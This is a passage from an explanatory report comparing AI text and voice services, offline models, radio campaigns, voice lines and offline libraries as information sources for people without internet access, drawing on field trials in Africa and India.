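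Björkegren argues that operators charge far more than messages cost them. Where governments regulate what one operator can charge another for delivering a message, the average is $0.06 per 100, which suggests a markup of up to 9,000 percent. This is an upper estimate. Operators don't publish their costs, and large customers may negotiate discounts. But Ghana's price shows that messages can be cheap. Entrepreneurs told Björkegren that they had shelved farming and pregnancy advice services because of the cost. Björkegren wants regulators to question the prices. Cheaper messages could bring more spam, but Björkegren thinks penalties and easy ways to unsubscribe could limit it.

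An operator can avoid the markup by selling AI on its own network, as Africell does in Sierra Leone with AfriGPT. Levine's *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything* gives the price as $0.03 for a day of unlimited messages or $0.44 for a month. At the median price an outside company would pay, $0.44 would cover eight replies. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Johanna Barop* puts use in Sierra Leone at more than 6,000 interactions a day, so AfriGPT handles about as many in a week as the teachers' chatbot did in 17 months. The drawback is that customers get whichever model their operator has chosen.

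AfriGPT limits both questions and answers to 160 characters and handles each message without the earlier ones. A recipe for a rehydration drink would fit, but probably without the signs that a child needs a clinic. If a farmer asks about yellow leaves and then texts "what if it rains?", the model receives only the second question. Asking the farmer which crop they grow wouldn't help either, because the model would receive the reply without the original question.

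Even $0.44 seems too much for some people. Levine reports that many users buy a day's access once every few months and use it heavily that day. They may save questions that can wait, such as how to store seed, but a parent whose child falls ill needs an answer at once. Fewer than half of adults in Sierra Leone own a phone of any kind, so most would have to borrow one, and the owner could read the messages.

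Levine and Johanna Barop are studying who uses AfriGPT and for what. They expect its users to ask more about farming and schoolwork than ChatGPT users do, and to show a similar interest in cooking and relationships. They have not yet published results, so it is unclear how often AfriGPT is right or whether its users end up better informed.

### AI by phone call

A third of adults in Africa lack basic reading and writing skills, according to the Center for Global Development. A text service is of little use to them without help, but a voice line avoids this problem. Most voice lines play recordings from a menu, while a line with AI lets callers ask a question in their own words.

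Viamo, a company that runs phone lines with recorded messages in 25 countries, added an AI service called Ask Viamo Anything to its Zambian line in May 2023. Software turned the caller's speech into text, ChatGPT wrote an answer, and other software read it aloud. Customers of the mobile operator MTN could make ten free calls to the line each month. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) reports that people who used the AI service called the line an average of 25 times in the 20 weeks after its launch, up from five in the 20 weeks before. That average of five or six calls a month was within the free allowance.

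The increase suggests that people wanted to ask their own questions. But Viamo had invited callers who preferred English and already used the line often, and Deshpande gives no figures for similar callers who weren't invited. Some of the extra calls could also have come from people repeating questions the software had misheard.

Viamo reports that callers asked 489 questions in the first two weeks and received 453 "valid" answers, or 93 percent. It does not explain how it judged validity, so a clear but wrong answer about HIV treatment might have counted. The company also found that women were as likely as men to choose the service, which matters because women are less likely to be online. In November 2024, Viamo opened the service to everyone who used the line.

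The service worked only in English, which is Zambia's official language but the first language of only about 2 percent of its people. Many more speak it as a second language, though probably not the rural people with little schooling who most need a service that works by speech.

Speech also takes more computing than text. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (Jiang, Fu and Zhu, 2026) reports that a minute of conversation with an AI system that processes sound directly costs about 49 times as much as the same exchange in writing. Long calls are especially expensive because such systems usually process the whole conversation again each time the caller speaks. If each exchange adds one unit of sound, ten exchanges in one call require 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of processing, while ten separate calls require 10. Storing some of the earlier work reduces the cost, but the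 cost still grows with the length of the call.

Poor connections can also cause a voice system to interrupt callers, because it treats silence as the end of a turn and a gap in the signal sounds the same. In tests with lost data, Jiang and colleagues found that an ordinary system wrongly interrupted the speaker 46 percent of the time. Their software monitors the connection and waits longer when data is missing, which reduced false interruptions to 0.9 percent. It also cut the cost of each turn in long conversations by a factor of up to 24.9 while keeping most of the quality of the answers. The tests used stored audio and simulated faults, so calls from a basic phone in a village may fail in other ways.

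Voice and text services need only the older 2G network. In the Rohingya camps, where the authorities cut mobile internet in 2019 but left 2G on, such services could in principle have kept working. They would have stopped during Iran's January 2026 shutdown, which also disrupted phone calls. Privacy is also a concern because the operator can connect each question to a phone number, and the company running the service may keep a record. Viamo's callers reported feeling comfortable asking about sensitive topics, but refugees who believe a government monitors their calls might not.

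### Models that run without a network

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, and a device that can store and run the file doesn't need a connection to answer questions. How much memory it needs depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how precisely the device stores each one:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 14 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes about 7 gigabytes. That is too much for most cheap phones, but it fits on a good laptop, which could serve a school or clinic over local Wi-Fi. A model with 1 billion parameters at the same precision takes about half a gigabyte, which many smartphones can handle. Smaller models usually contain less information and make more mistakes, so the people with the cheapest phones would get the worst answers.

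Once the model is on the device, each question costs only the electricity to answer it, but downloading the model can be expensive. At Sierra Leone's data price, half a gigabyte costs about 50 cents, and the same amount of data would carry more than 600,000 AI answers over WhatsApp. People with even an occasional signal would therefore use far less data by sending questions to a remote model. A local model makes more sense where there is no signal, during an internet shutdown, or for questions a person doesn't want to send to anyone.

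A local model also has no information about anything that happened after its training, unless someone adds documents for it to consult. This is a serious problem for questions about maize prices, border rules or a clinic's new vaccination day, though it matters little for how to treat diarrhea, which changes slowly. Text and voice services are easier to keep current because the company can update one central system for everyone, but that system won't have the clinic's new day unless the clinic publishes it or tells the company. Björkegren gives the hours of a local market as an example of information that AI systems will lack until somebody records it digitally.

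The narrow tools that the World Bank calls small AI avoid some of these problems because they do only one job. *Towards Model as a Library* (2026) proposes using such a tool to help people who can't read well fill in forms offline in their own language. Many form questions accept only a few answers, such as yes, no or a number, so a model has much less to recognize than in an open conversation. The proposed system would build on form software that aid organizations already use. It would help organizations collect information from people, but it would not answer people's own questions.

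Nobody seems to have published a field trial testing whether people who are offline learn more or make better decisions with a general AI model that runs on a phone or local server. The case for these models still depends on what the technology can do and on tests of the models themselves.

### Languages that models know less well

All of these services depend on how well a model handles the user's language. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models performed well in some of the most common ones, such as Swahili and Yoruba, but unevenly in the others because developers start with the languages that have the most speakers. This approach reaches the most people for a given effort, but it serves speakers of smaller languages last, and many of them also live in places with poor connections.

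Akera and colleagues, who work at Sunbird AI in Uganda, think it is more efficient to build models for a region. They adapted Qwen 3, an open Chinese model, to Ugandan languages and produced versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download. By the formula above, the smaller version needs about 7 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. In October 2025 they reported that these models understood most Ugandan languages better than any other model. They may still be too unreliable for medical advice, and newer general models may have caught up. Björkegren said in August 2026 that people working in the field were finding models much better in languages other than English than a few years earlier.

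AI models that write a language well may still misunderstand it over the phone. Leading models handle written Swahili well, but the Center for Global Development lists it among the languages in which speech recognition got 30 to 50 percent of words wrong in 2025, compared with less than 5 percent for English and Spanish. For 12-word questions, an error rate of 5 percent means roughly one wrong word in every two questions, while a rate of 40 percent means about five in each. A model can often guess what someone meant despite one wrong word, but with five it may answer a question the caller didn't ask, and the caller may not notice if the answer sounds plausible.

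A voice line can reduce errors from misheard questions by repeating each question and asking the caller to confirm it, though this makes the call longer. It can also limit callers to a few topics, which makes their words easier to recognize but makes the service more like a recorded menu. Viamo and MTN have been testing Miss Baza, a line in Rwanda that is meant to work in Kinyarwanda, English and French.

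Björkegren notes that people may speak a dialect or switch languages partway through, for example into French for a medical condition. A test on clean recordings of one language at a time would miss these problems. Even a model that interprets every word correctly may lack information about which illnesses are common in the area or what equipment the local school has.

### Asking through someone else

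A person with no phone, or none that works in their language, can still ask someone who has one. This requires little of the person beyond the walk and perhaps a favor, and it works for someone who can't read. The helper can also rephrase the question, translate the answer and reject advice that makes no sense locally.

Whether the helper improves the answers depends on how many mistakes they catch and how many they add. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot 100 questions for customers, and it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The shopkeeper notices half of the mistakes and withholds those answers, but garbles one in ten of the correct ones. Customers then receive 95 answers, of which 14 are wrong, five because of the chatbot and nine because of the shopkeeper. If they had read the chatbot's answers themselves, only 10 out of 100 would have been wrong. If the shopkeeper instead read each answer aloud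 from the screen and garbled only one in fifty of the correct ones, customers would receive about seven wrong answers.

Professionals should catch more of an AI's mistakes than a shopkeeper would, at least in their own field. The clinicians in Nairobi who made fewer errors with an AI assistant had medical training and a tool adapted to their clinics. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, from the global health nonprofit PATH, describes a trial that would bring similar help to health workers who have only a basic phone. Community health extension workers in Kano and Oyo states can call a free number, ask an AI system a medical question and hear the answer. PATH is running the trial with Viamo and several universities and health organizations.

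The Nigerian approach needs far fewer phones and calls than a service for the public, since one health worker sees many patients. It also gives the answer to someone who can examine the patient. But a worker who trusts the system too much may pass on its mistakes. To find out whether patients benefit, the researchers would need to check both whether the system's answers are correct and what workers do after a call.

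### Chatbots in aid work

Aid organizations are often well placed to offer AI because they already have contact with people who lack other sources of information. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered 832 recipients in rural Rwanda a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp alongside payments of about $1,000. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the recipients sent 21,000 messages, or about four per person a month, close to the rate among teachers in Sierra Leone. They asked about the program and how to spend the money, as GiveDirectly had expected, but also about sick children, market prices, family conflicts and things they couldn't easily discuss with anyone they knew.

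The messages show that very poor people can find many uses for a general chatbot, at least when they have a phone and have just received a large sum of money. They don't show whether the chatbot's answers were right. An aid organization's chatbot also carries a particular risk, because people may take its answers as the organization's word. If it wrongly tells a woman that her sister will receive a payment too, the sister may borrow against that payment.

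The same risk is more serious for refugees, who could lose their asylum claim because of a wrong answer about a deadline. Organizations can limit the chatbot to material they have checked, and they can have staff read each answer before it goes out. The International Rescue Committee has tried both in Signpost, its online information service for displaced people, where AI has drafted replies from the service's own articles for staff to review.

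Staff review makes errors less likely but limits how many people a service can help. If checking a reply takes two minutes, one person can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. A service as busy as AfriGPT in Sierra Leone would need 25 people doing nothing else. An organization could check only the answers about law, medicine and money, and release the rest automatically. But it would then depend on software to recognize dangerous questions in languages the software may misunderstand.

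## Radio and recorded phone messages

An expert can help more people by checking a radio script, which many people hear, than by checking a chatbot's reply to one person. Radio listeners also don't need an internet connection, a phone or the ability to read. A phone line with recorded messages can give thousands of callers the same checked answer, and some lines let callers ask their own questions. Researchers have tested both radio and recorded phone messages in large randomized trials, so there is better evidence on them than on AI services for offline people.

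Radio is still the most common source of news in much of Africa. In the early 2020s, about two-thirds of adults in more than 30 African countries told the survey network Afrobarometer that they got news from the radio at least a few times a week. The benefit of listening depends heavily on what the station broadcasts.

### Clinic visits and child deaths in Burkina Faso

From March 2012 to January 2015, the nonprofit Development Media International ran a child health campaign on seven community radio stations in Burkina Faso. Listeners heard one-minute dramas about ten times a day on subjects such as taking a feverish child to a clinic. The stations also ran a two-hour show every weekday evening, and listeners could phone in afterward. The campaign covered about 2.4 million people, according to *Cost-effectiveness and economies of scale of a mass radio campaign*.

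*Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that randomly assigned 14 areas to receive the campaign or not. At the end, 82 percent of mothers in the campaign areas recognized its broadcasts, compared with 21 percent in the other areas. Some of that 21 percent probably said yes out of politeness or were thinking of another program.

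In the first year, clinic consultations for children under five rose by 40 percent in the campaign areas and 21 percent in the others. After allowing for seasons, long-term trends and differences between the areas, the researchers estimated that the campaign had raised consultations by 35 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 16 percent in the third. However, a simpler comparison of the areas showed no clear effect, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

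The campaign had no detectable effect on child deaths. Deaths between the ages of one month and five years fell from 93 to 59 per 1,000 live births in the comparison areas and from 125 to 85 in the campaign areas. After adjustment for earlier differences, the risk of death was the same in both groups of areas, but the true effect could have been anything from an 18 percent reduction to a 22 percent increase. Development Media International had predicted a reduction of 16 to 23 percent by the third year, so the trial could not rule out the low end of that forecast.

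A large increase in clinic visits can save too few lives for a trial to detect. Suppose 100 children in a district would die without a campaign, 40 of them from illnesses that a clinic can cure. If the campaign persuades the parents of 10 of these 40 to take them to a clinic, and the clinic cures half of the 10, deaths fall by 5 percent. The trial was designed to detect a fall of 20 percent. Mortality was also falling everywhere, perhaps because the government had handed out free bed nets and introduced new vaccines.

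Distance from a clinic seems to have limited the broadcasts' effect. Among families within two kilometers of a clinic, the share of parents who said they had sought care for a sick child rose by about 23 percentage points more in campaign areas than in comparison areas. Among those two to five kilometers away, the difference was 14 points. Families farther away, who included 59 percent of the mothers surveyed in the campaign areas, showed no gain. Sarrassat and colleagues also suggest that poor care may have discouraged some parents from returning.

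Murray, Head and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling the effect of a mass radio campaign on child mortality*, used the clinic data to model how many deaths the campaign might have prevented. To do this, they had to assume how much good each extra visit does, which the trial could not confirm. Several of the researchers worked for Development Media International.

The campaign did less to change daily habits. *Behavior Change After 20 Months of a Radio Campaign* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2015) found that, partway through the campaign, more mothers reported seeking care for diarrhea and getting treatment for breathing trouble. It found little or no difference in exclusive breastfeeding, handwashing with soap or use of bed nets. A mother has to wash her hands many times a day without seeing an obvious benefit, but she takes a child to a clinic only occasionally and may soon see the child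 recover.

### Contraception and the views of neighbors

A later trial in Burkina Faso separated the effect of having a radio from the effect of what it played. For *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) worked with 16 community stations. Eight, chosen at random, broadcast a family planning campaign by Development Media International, Murray's employer, from June 2016 to December 2018, while the other eight kept their usual programs. In both groups of stations' broadcast areas, the researchers also offered solar-powered radios to women in a random half of the households without one.

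Offering women a radio raised the share using modern contraception by 5.3 percentage points in the campaign areas but lowered it by 4.6 points in the other areas. If radios had no effect in those other areas, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about four times in 100, so the evidence for the fall is fairly convincing, but the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere.

Women who received radios in areas without the campaign did not become more misinformed about contraception or want more children. Contraceptive use fell most, by 8.7 points, among those who had not wanted to become pregnant but were not using contraception when the trial began. Glennerster and colleagues think the radios made women more aware of what their neighbors thought. Debates and call-in shows filled 17 percent of peak listening time, and men hosted 83 percent of it. Station managers described callers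 who condemned family planning, and hosts felt unprepared to contradict them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

The campaign replaced some of the call-in shows and corrected false beliefs. The share of women who believed that modern contraception causes sterility was 17 percent in campaign areas and 26 percent elsewhere. Overall, contraceptive use was 5.1 percentage points higher in campaign areas than in the other areas, where it was 29.5 percent. The number of children women wanted did not change. The share who had given birth in the past year was 15.9 percent with the campaign and 17.4 percent without it, but this difference could be due to chance, and births were not among the outcomes named in advance.

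Women who already knew more about contraception responded more strongly, with use rising from 35 to 43 percent. This fits the knowledge gap hypothesis, although such comparisons between groups were exploratory. The information also seems to have spread little by word of mouth, since women who had no radio at the start and were not given one used contraception at the same rate in campaign areas as elsewhere. Contraception may be too private for neighbors to share what they hear about it as readily as they would share market prices.

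### Radio and violence

Radio can also change what fighters do. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda and later spread into neighboring countries, abducted many of its fighters. Radio stations broadcast messages urging them to come home. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) tracks places over time and compares those with more and less radio coverage, using differences caused by hills blocking the signal. The broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces. This is stronger evidence of an effect on final outcomes than either trial in Burkina Faso provides.

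However, a working-paper version of *The Reach of Radio* reports that the rebels looted more as the broadcasts led fighters to leave. According to the American Economic Association, higher cotton prices made the broadcasts more effective and higher peanut prices made them less effective, for reasons the researchers could not identify. *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016) describes cooperation with military forces on the messaging. A fighter in the forest could reasonably have suspected a trap and had no safe way to check.

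In Rwanda in 1994, members of the Hutu majority, led by extremists in the government, killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about 100 days. The radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made it clear that the authorities would not punish killers. It was also a popular source of news, and people who urgently needed facts had reason to listen to it. On the morning after the president's assassination, RTLM reported on the situation, while the government's Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music.

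Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared the number of people prosecuted for genocide in Rwandan villages where hills blocked the signal of the radio station RTLM to different degrees. The study attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent, to the broadcasts. Coverage by another station, which did not incite violence, had no such effect. The study also found some evidence that RTLM had more influence where people had less education.

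Much of RTLM's estimated influence was in places its signal didn't reach. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 6,000 militia members' participation to signal coverage in their own village and 16,000 to coverage in neighboring villages. Militia members who heard the broadcasts may have gone to places without coverage to recruit others. Unlike the contraception campaign, RTLM addressed organized groups that were actively recruiting.

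Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, questions whether signal coverage is a good measure of listening. By Yanagizawa-Drott's measure, about 20 percent of the population had reception, yet 34 percent of households owned a radio. People could carry radios to hillside fields or listen with neighbors. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding radio coverage to the model did not improve its predictions of how many people in a village took part in the genocide.

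Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make the effect look smaller than it was. But these errors may not have been random, because hills affected where people lived and worked as well as where they could hear the station. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that local people recruited most of them in person. The 10 percent estimate is compatible with those interviews, since it implies that most of the violence had other causes, but it is far from certain.

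Ten years after the genocide, the Rwandan radio drama *New Dawn* tried to reduce prejudice and conflict. In it, violence divides two fictional communities, and a boy and girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, randomly assigned 12 communities to hear either this drama or one about health. In each community, 40 adults gathered once a month for a year to listen to four episodes on a portable stereo.

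The drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs. They were no more likely than the comparison group to believe that marriage between groups brings peace or that bystanders share responsibility for violence. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, contrary to what the drama taught. But they were more likely to think people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about traumatic experiences. They were also less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. For a person with a 50 percent chance of saying this, the drama lowered the chance to about 40 percent.

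Listeners also changed their behavior, disagreeing more openly and cooperating more. Paluck concludes that a program may reduce conflict more by changing what people see as normal than by changing their private beliefs. If so, a test of knowledge would miss much of radio's effect. The same mechanism could explain why ordinary radio discouraged contraception in Burkina Faso and why RTLM's assurances of impunity were dangerous.

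In Paluck's trial, nearly all participants heard every episode of the drama together. An ordinary broadcast could have a smaller effect, since people miss episodes or listen to something else. But group listening is common in Rwanda. Only 53 percent of participants owned a radio, and most of the others listened with family or neighbors.

### A voice line for cotton farmers

Radio can tell farmers about a common pest, but a farmer with an unusual one needs to ask somebody. *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020) describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that gave 800 cotton farmers, but not another 400, free access to a voice line called Avaaj Otalo. Callers could record any farming question, get a recorded reply from an agronomist, and listen to other farmers' questions and the answers. The service also called farmers once a week with news about weather, pests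 and crops, choosing topics partly by polling a random group of them.

Over two years, almost 90 percent of the farmers with access called the line, and 40 percent asked a question. They called 22 times on average. In total they spent more than two and a half hours on their own calls and about four hours listening to the weekly messages. Their trust in phone services for farming advice rose from almost zero to more than six on a ten-point scale.

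With the line available, farmers relied less on shopkeepers for advice about pesticides and less on their own experience for decisions about fertilizer. The shopkeepers earned commissions on what they sold. When Cole and Fernando's team audited 36 nearby shops, shopkeepers seldom gave advice specific to the farmer's problem and often recommended pesticides that no longer worked against the main pests. Relying less on shopkeepers may have helped farmers even where the agronomists' advice was imperfect. The service did not provide prices, and farmers did not become more likely to use their phones to find them.

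Farmers with access followed more of the recommended practices for cotton and spent about 20 percent more on seed and 15 percent more on irrigation. They scored about 3 percent higher on a test of 44 farming questions. These changes in knowledge and practice are uncertain because they were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

The trial found no consistent increase in harvests or profits. An earlier draft, *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2016), reported yields 28 percent higher for cumin, and 8.6 percent higher for cotton among farmers who received reminders to use the line. The published paper describes its yield estimates as too imprecise to support such a conclusion. Rain and pests vary so much between farms and years that 1,200 farmers may be too few to detect a useful gain. Or the extra spending on seed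 and water may have brought no profit.

Farmers whose friends had access did not change whose advice they used. But among farmers outside the trial, those who had more contacts who had access lost less cotton to pests, so some advice may have spread. All the participants owned a mobile phone, so the trial provides little evidence about households without one.

### News recorded by callers

Some voice lines also carry information from villages to officials. CGNet Swara, which began in central India in 2010, lets anyone record a news report by phone. Journalists review the reports, and other callers can then listen to them. The service is meant especially for the 80 million members of India's tribal communities, many of whom have no access to mainstream media.

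Officials sometimes respond to complaints. In 2016, women in Chhattisgarh reported that their village had received a handpump after they complained of having to drink dirty water, according to Business Standard's *A voice for everyone*. In a village in Madhya Pradesh, 550 poor households received overdue subsidized grain soon after a caller reported the problem.

By 2015, CGNet Swara had received more than 575,000 calls, published over 6,900 reports and counted 287 problems solved, or about one for every 24 reports. This ratio is only a rough guide to the service's success, because many reports were not about problems and officials might have solved some problems anyway. But a voice line like this addresses an injustice Fricker described, in which people with power disregard what others know. Officials find it harder to ignore a recording that journalists and people in other villages can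 hear than a complaint made at a counter.

### Battery radios when networks fail

A voice line stops working when the phone network does, but a battery radio keeps working as long as a station is on the air. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene knocked out power, running water and phone service across much of western North Carolina. Blue Ridge Public Radio in Asheville stayed on the air and carried the county's emergency briefings. People listened in their cars and on battery radios to find out where to get water and which roads were open. Commercial stations aired calls from people looking for relatives, so listeners could help answer one another's questions.

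On April 28, 2025, a power cut hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal and lasted for much of the day. Mobile service failed in many places as backup batteries ran down. People rushed to buy battery radios, and crowds gathered around parked cars to hear the news. Stations could tell them that the cut affected both countries and what was happening to trains and hospitals, but not what had caused it, because the authorities did not yet know. Rumors of a cyberattack spread.

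These events show that people turn to radio when other sources fail, but they don't show how accurate people's beliefs were afterward. Both took place in rich countries, where many stations have generators and many people have car radios. In Burkina Faso, nearly all the women interviewed still had the solar radios that Glennerster and colleagues had given them a year and a half earlier, but only 62 percent of the radios worked.

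### Cost, questions and control

The trials allow a rough comparison of the two channels. The costs below are calculated from figures reported by Glennerster and colleagues and by Cole and Fernando.

| | Radio campaign | Voice line with recorded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone near a working radio with a signal | Anyone who can use a phone with a signal |
| Cost per year | 9 to 25 cents per resident in Burkina Faso | $2 to $9 per farmer in India |
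| Questions | A few listeners get on the air | Every caller can ask and wait for a reply |
| Privacy | Nobody records who listens | The operator can see who called |
| Ways to cut it off | Close, seize or jam the station | Block the number or shut down the network |

The radio figure includes every resident, even infants and people who never listen, so it is not directly comparable to the voice line's cost. For each additional woman using contraception, the radio campaign cost $39 a year in the trial and an estimated $7 when it expanded nationwide. Nobody has calculated an equivalent for the voice line, such as the cost per farmer who changed pesticides.

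Both channels become cheaper per person as they grow. The Gujarat line cost about $7 per farmer for nine months, while a similar service for almost 600,000 farmers in the Indian state of Odisha cost about $2 per farmer a year. But each new question on a voice line still needs an answer. AI could reduce that work, but AI-answered lines make errors. Farmers in Gujarat were willing to pay about $2 on average for nine months, well below the cost there but probably enough to cover a service as large as Odisha's.

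Radio suits information that many people need at once, such as a storm warning or the signs of measles. A voice line is better for questions that depend on a particular field or illness. A station can combine the two by inviting calls, but experience in Burkina Faso suggests it should have someone in the studio who can correct callers.

A single station is also an easy target for anyone trying to control what people hear. In April 2024, Burkina Faso's military government suspended the BBC and Voice of America, the US international broadcaster, for two weeks over their coverage of a report that the army had massacred civilians. Armed groups can close a station by threatening its staff. One of the eight stations in the contraception campaign had to stop broadcasting the campaign after six months because of insecurity. Listeners may still be able to pick up a station from across a border, but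 a phone company has to obey the government that licenses it.

Cuts in foreign aid now threaten radio stations that governments have not closed. The United States canceled most of its foreign aid programs in early 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. In 2023, the agency supported more than 700 independent news outlets worldwide. Voice of America also stopped broadcasting in March 2025, when the US government put nearly all of the broadcaster's staff on leave. There seems to be no reliable count of how many local stations have closed or cut programs as a result.

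Stations can lose training and equipment as well as program money. *The Saturation+ Approach to Behavior Change* (Murray, Remes and colleagues, 2015) describes how stations in the child health campaign gave free airtime in return for training, equipment and investment in solar power. A station that loses such a partner may have to broadcast for fewer hours or fill the time with cheaper programs, such as call-in shows. USAID also helped pay for the contraception trial and the Gujarat trial, so its closure may leave researchers with less money to test which broadcasts and voice lines work.

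## Offline libraries, hand-carried files and word of mouth

A village that loses its radio station can still use stored information, and people can still carry files and news from place to place without a license, transmitter or signal. But information arrives late this way, and people depend heavily on whoever chose the files or passed on the news.

### What an offline library holds

An offline library is a stored copy of reference material, such as Wikipedia, that people use without a connection. Kiwix, a Swiss nonprofit, makes free software that packs a whole website into one compressed file with a search index. English Wikipedia takes up more than 100 gigabytes with pictures and roughly half that without them. A selection of medical articles fits into about two gigabytes, which many cheap phones can hold. Readers can search and follow links as they would online, except for links that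 lead outside the file. They read the pages as Wikipedia's editors wrote them, whereas an AI model on a phone composes its own answers.

Kolibri, teaching software from the American nonprofit Learning Equality, stores videos, exercises and books on one computer, and pupils open them on other devices over a local network. Teachers can assign lessons and see who has finished them. Internet-in-a-Box is a small server, often built around a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. It creates its own Wi-Fi network, and anyone nearby with a phone can open Wikipedia, maps or Kolibri's lessons in a browser, without a SIM card or data plan.

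Someone has to bring updates to an offline library. Kiwix users normally replace the whole file with a newer one, while Kolibri can fetch just the changed items from the internet, a USB drive or another computer running Kolibri. Downloading a large library over a mobile network is unaffordable in many places. *Restricted Access* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza, 2022) puts the price of a gigabyte in Malawi at 18 percent of an average month's income, so 100 gigabytes would cost a year and a half of income. Copying the file from a visitor's hard drive takes an hour or two and costs almost nothing.

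An offline copy goes out of date faster on some subjects than on others. If 1 percent of the facts on a subject go out of date each year, about 97 percent are still right after three years (0.99³). If 20 percent change each year, as they might in a list of government officials, only about half are still right after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the reader can't tell which ones. Even subjects that change slowly occasionally change in ways that matter. In 2011 a major trial found that treating people with HIV makes them far less likely to pass it on, so a library copied in 2010 would lack one of the most useful facts about the disease.

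### A year of Wikipedia in Malawian schools

The best evidence on what an offline library could do comes from a trial of restricted online access at four government boarding schools in Malawi, where students otherwise had no internet access and risked suspension for having a phone. Derksen and her coauthors randomly chose 301 of 1,508 students to use a "digital library", a classroom with 12 devices that could open only Wikipedia and its dictionary. It was open on evenings and weekends from November 2017 to June 2018. Students logged in with anonymous usernames, so nobody could tell which student had read which page.

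The average student spent 29 hours on Wikipedia over the year and opened 878 different pages, mostly about people, entertainment, music and sports. Students spent 22 percent of their time on pages related to the school syllabus. Almost everything they read was in English. The Wikipedia in Chichewa, the main local language, had only a few hundred pages, and no student opened any of them.

At the end of the year, students with access scored 0.10 standard deviations higher in English than those without it. The gain was 0.20 among students who had started in the lower half of their class and about zero in the upper half. This shrank the gap in English between weaker and stronger students by about a fifth. In biology, the subject that students with access looked up most, the average gain of 0.06 could be due to chance, but weaker students gained 0.14.

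The opposite happened among the Kenyan business owners with an AI assistant, where the weaker ones did worse. One possible reason is that an encyclopedia article explains a subject without recommending what to do. Another is that the stronger students already read English well and had less to gain. Even the weaker students could read, though, and a library of text wouldn't help people who can't. Only about a quarter of Malawian women and a third of men had any secondary education when the trial began.

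Derksen and colleagues also tested whether students could find information by giving each one a question about the news and another about a school subject, with a prize for answering correctly two weeks later. About 60 percent of students with access answered the news question correctly, compared with 51 percent of those without. For the school question, the figures were 68 and 57 percent. This time the stronger students gained more, at least on the news question.

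Among the students without access who answered the news question correctly, 70 percent said they had learned the answer from a friend, and students often asked classmates with access to search for them. About a third of all students without access therefore learned the news from a friend. Comparing students with and without access understates the library's effect on the school, because the one student in five who had access passed information to many of the rest.

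A stored copy of Wikipedia would probably have produced most of the same exam results, because grammar and photosynthesis don't change during a school year. But a copy made at the start of the trial would have missed all 64 major world events that Wikipedia listed between then and the first of the final surveys. Students' reading about these events rose sharply in the week they happened. It took up only about three minutes per student out of 29 hours, but that count leaves out most Malawian and other African stories.

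Storing the pages would save only a modest amount. The program cost just under $4 per student a month, and the researchers estimated that free access to Wikipedia would bring it below $3. Most of the money went on devices and staff, which an offline library needs too. The staff may also have helped the program work, since students had to be reading on a device to stay in the room. Earlier programs that only gave schools books often had no effect on learning. Most programs that gave schools the full internet, which students tend to use for videos and games, also had no effect.

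### Questions the students did not ask

Access to the right page did not correct beliefs that students were sure of. In *Access to Online Information is Not Sex Education*, Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom (2026) followed the 301 students and 298 of those without access for five to seven years. About two-thirds of the students thought that a person who has unprotected sex once with an infected partner has a 100 percent chance of getting HIV. The true figure is below 1 percent. The mistake is dangerous because people who believe they must already be infected may stop taking precautions. Most students also thought that HIV treatment does nothing to prevent transmission, and that older men are no more likely than younger ones to have the virus.

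At the end of the school year, fewer than 5 percent of students got any given HIV question right, with or without access to Wikipedia, although its pages contained the correct answers. The researchers handed out the questions on paper, which should have prompted students to look them up, and asked again a few weeks later, but the results hardly changed. Years later, when most of the former students had smartphones, no more than 15 percent answered any of the HIV questions correctly.

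Lack of interest in the subject doesn't explain this, since students spent about 7 percent of their time on pages about sex and sexuality. But they spent only six minutes on average on HIV and other infections. They were confident in what they believed, so they had little reason to check. When students got an HIV question wrong in the second survey, they said they were certain or very certain 96 percent of the time. In the same way, someone who is sure of a wrong vaccination date won't look it up.

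Telling people directly worked better. During the last survey, interviewers read out a statement from the United Nations that people whose treatment has made the virus undetectable cannot transmit it. Afterward, 53 percent gave the correct answer. For the risk from a single act, the interviewers read out an accurate post by an anonymous Twitter user, and correct answers rose from 2 to 13 percent. The source may not explain the difference, because the two statements were also about different facts. The interviewers had also reworded the treatment question to match the statement, and people answered within minutes of hearing it. The result shows that many people will accept a correction, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they remember it.

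### Cuba's weekly package

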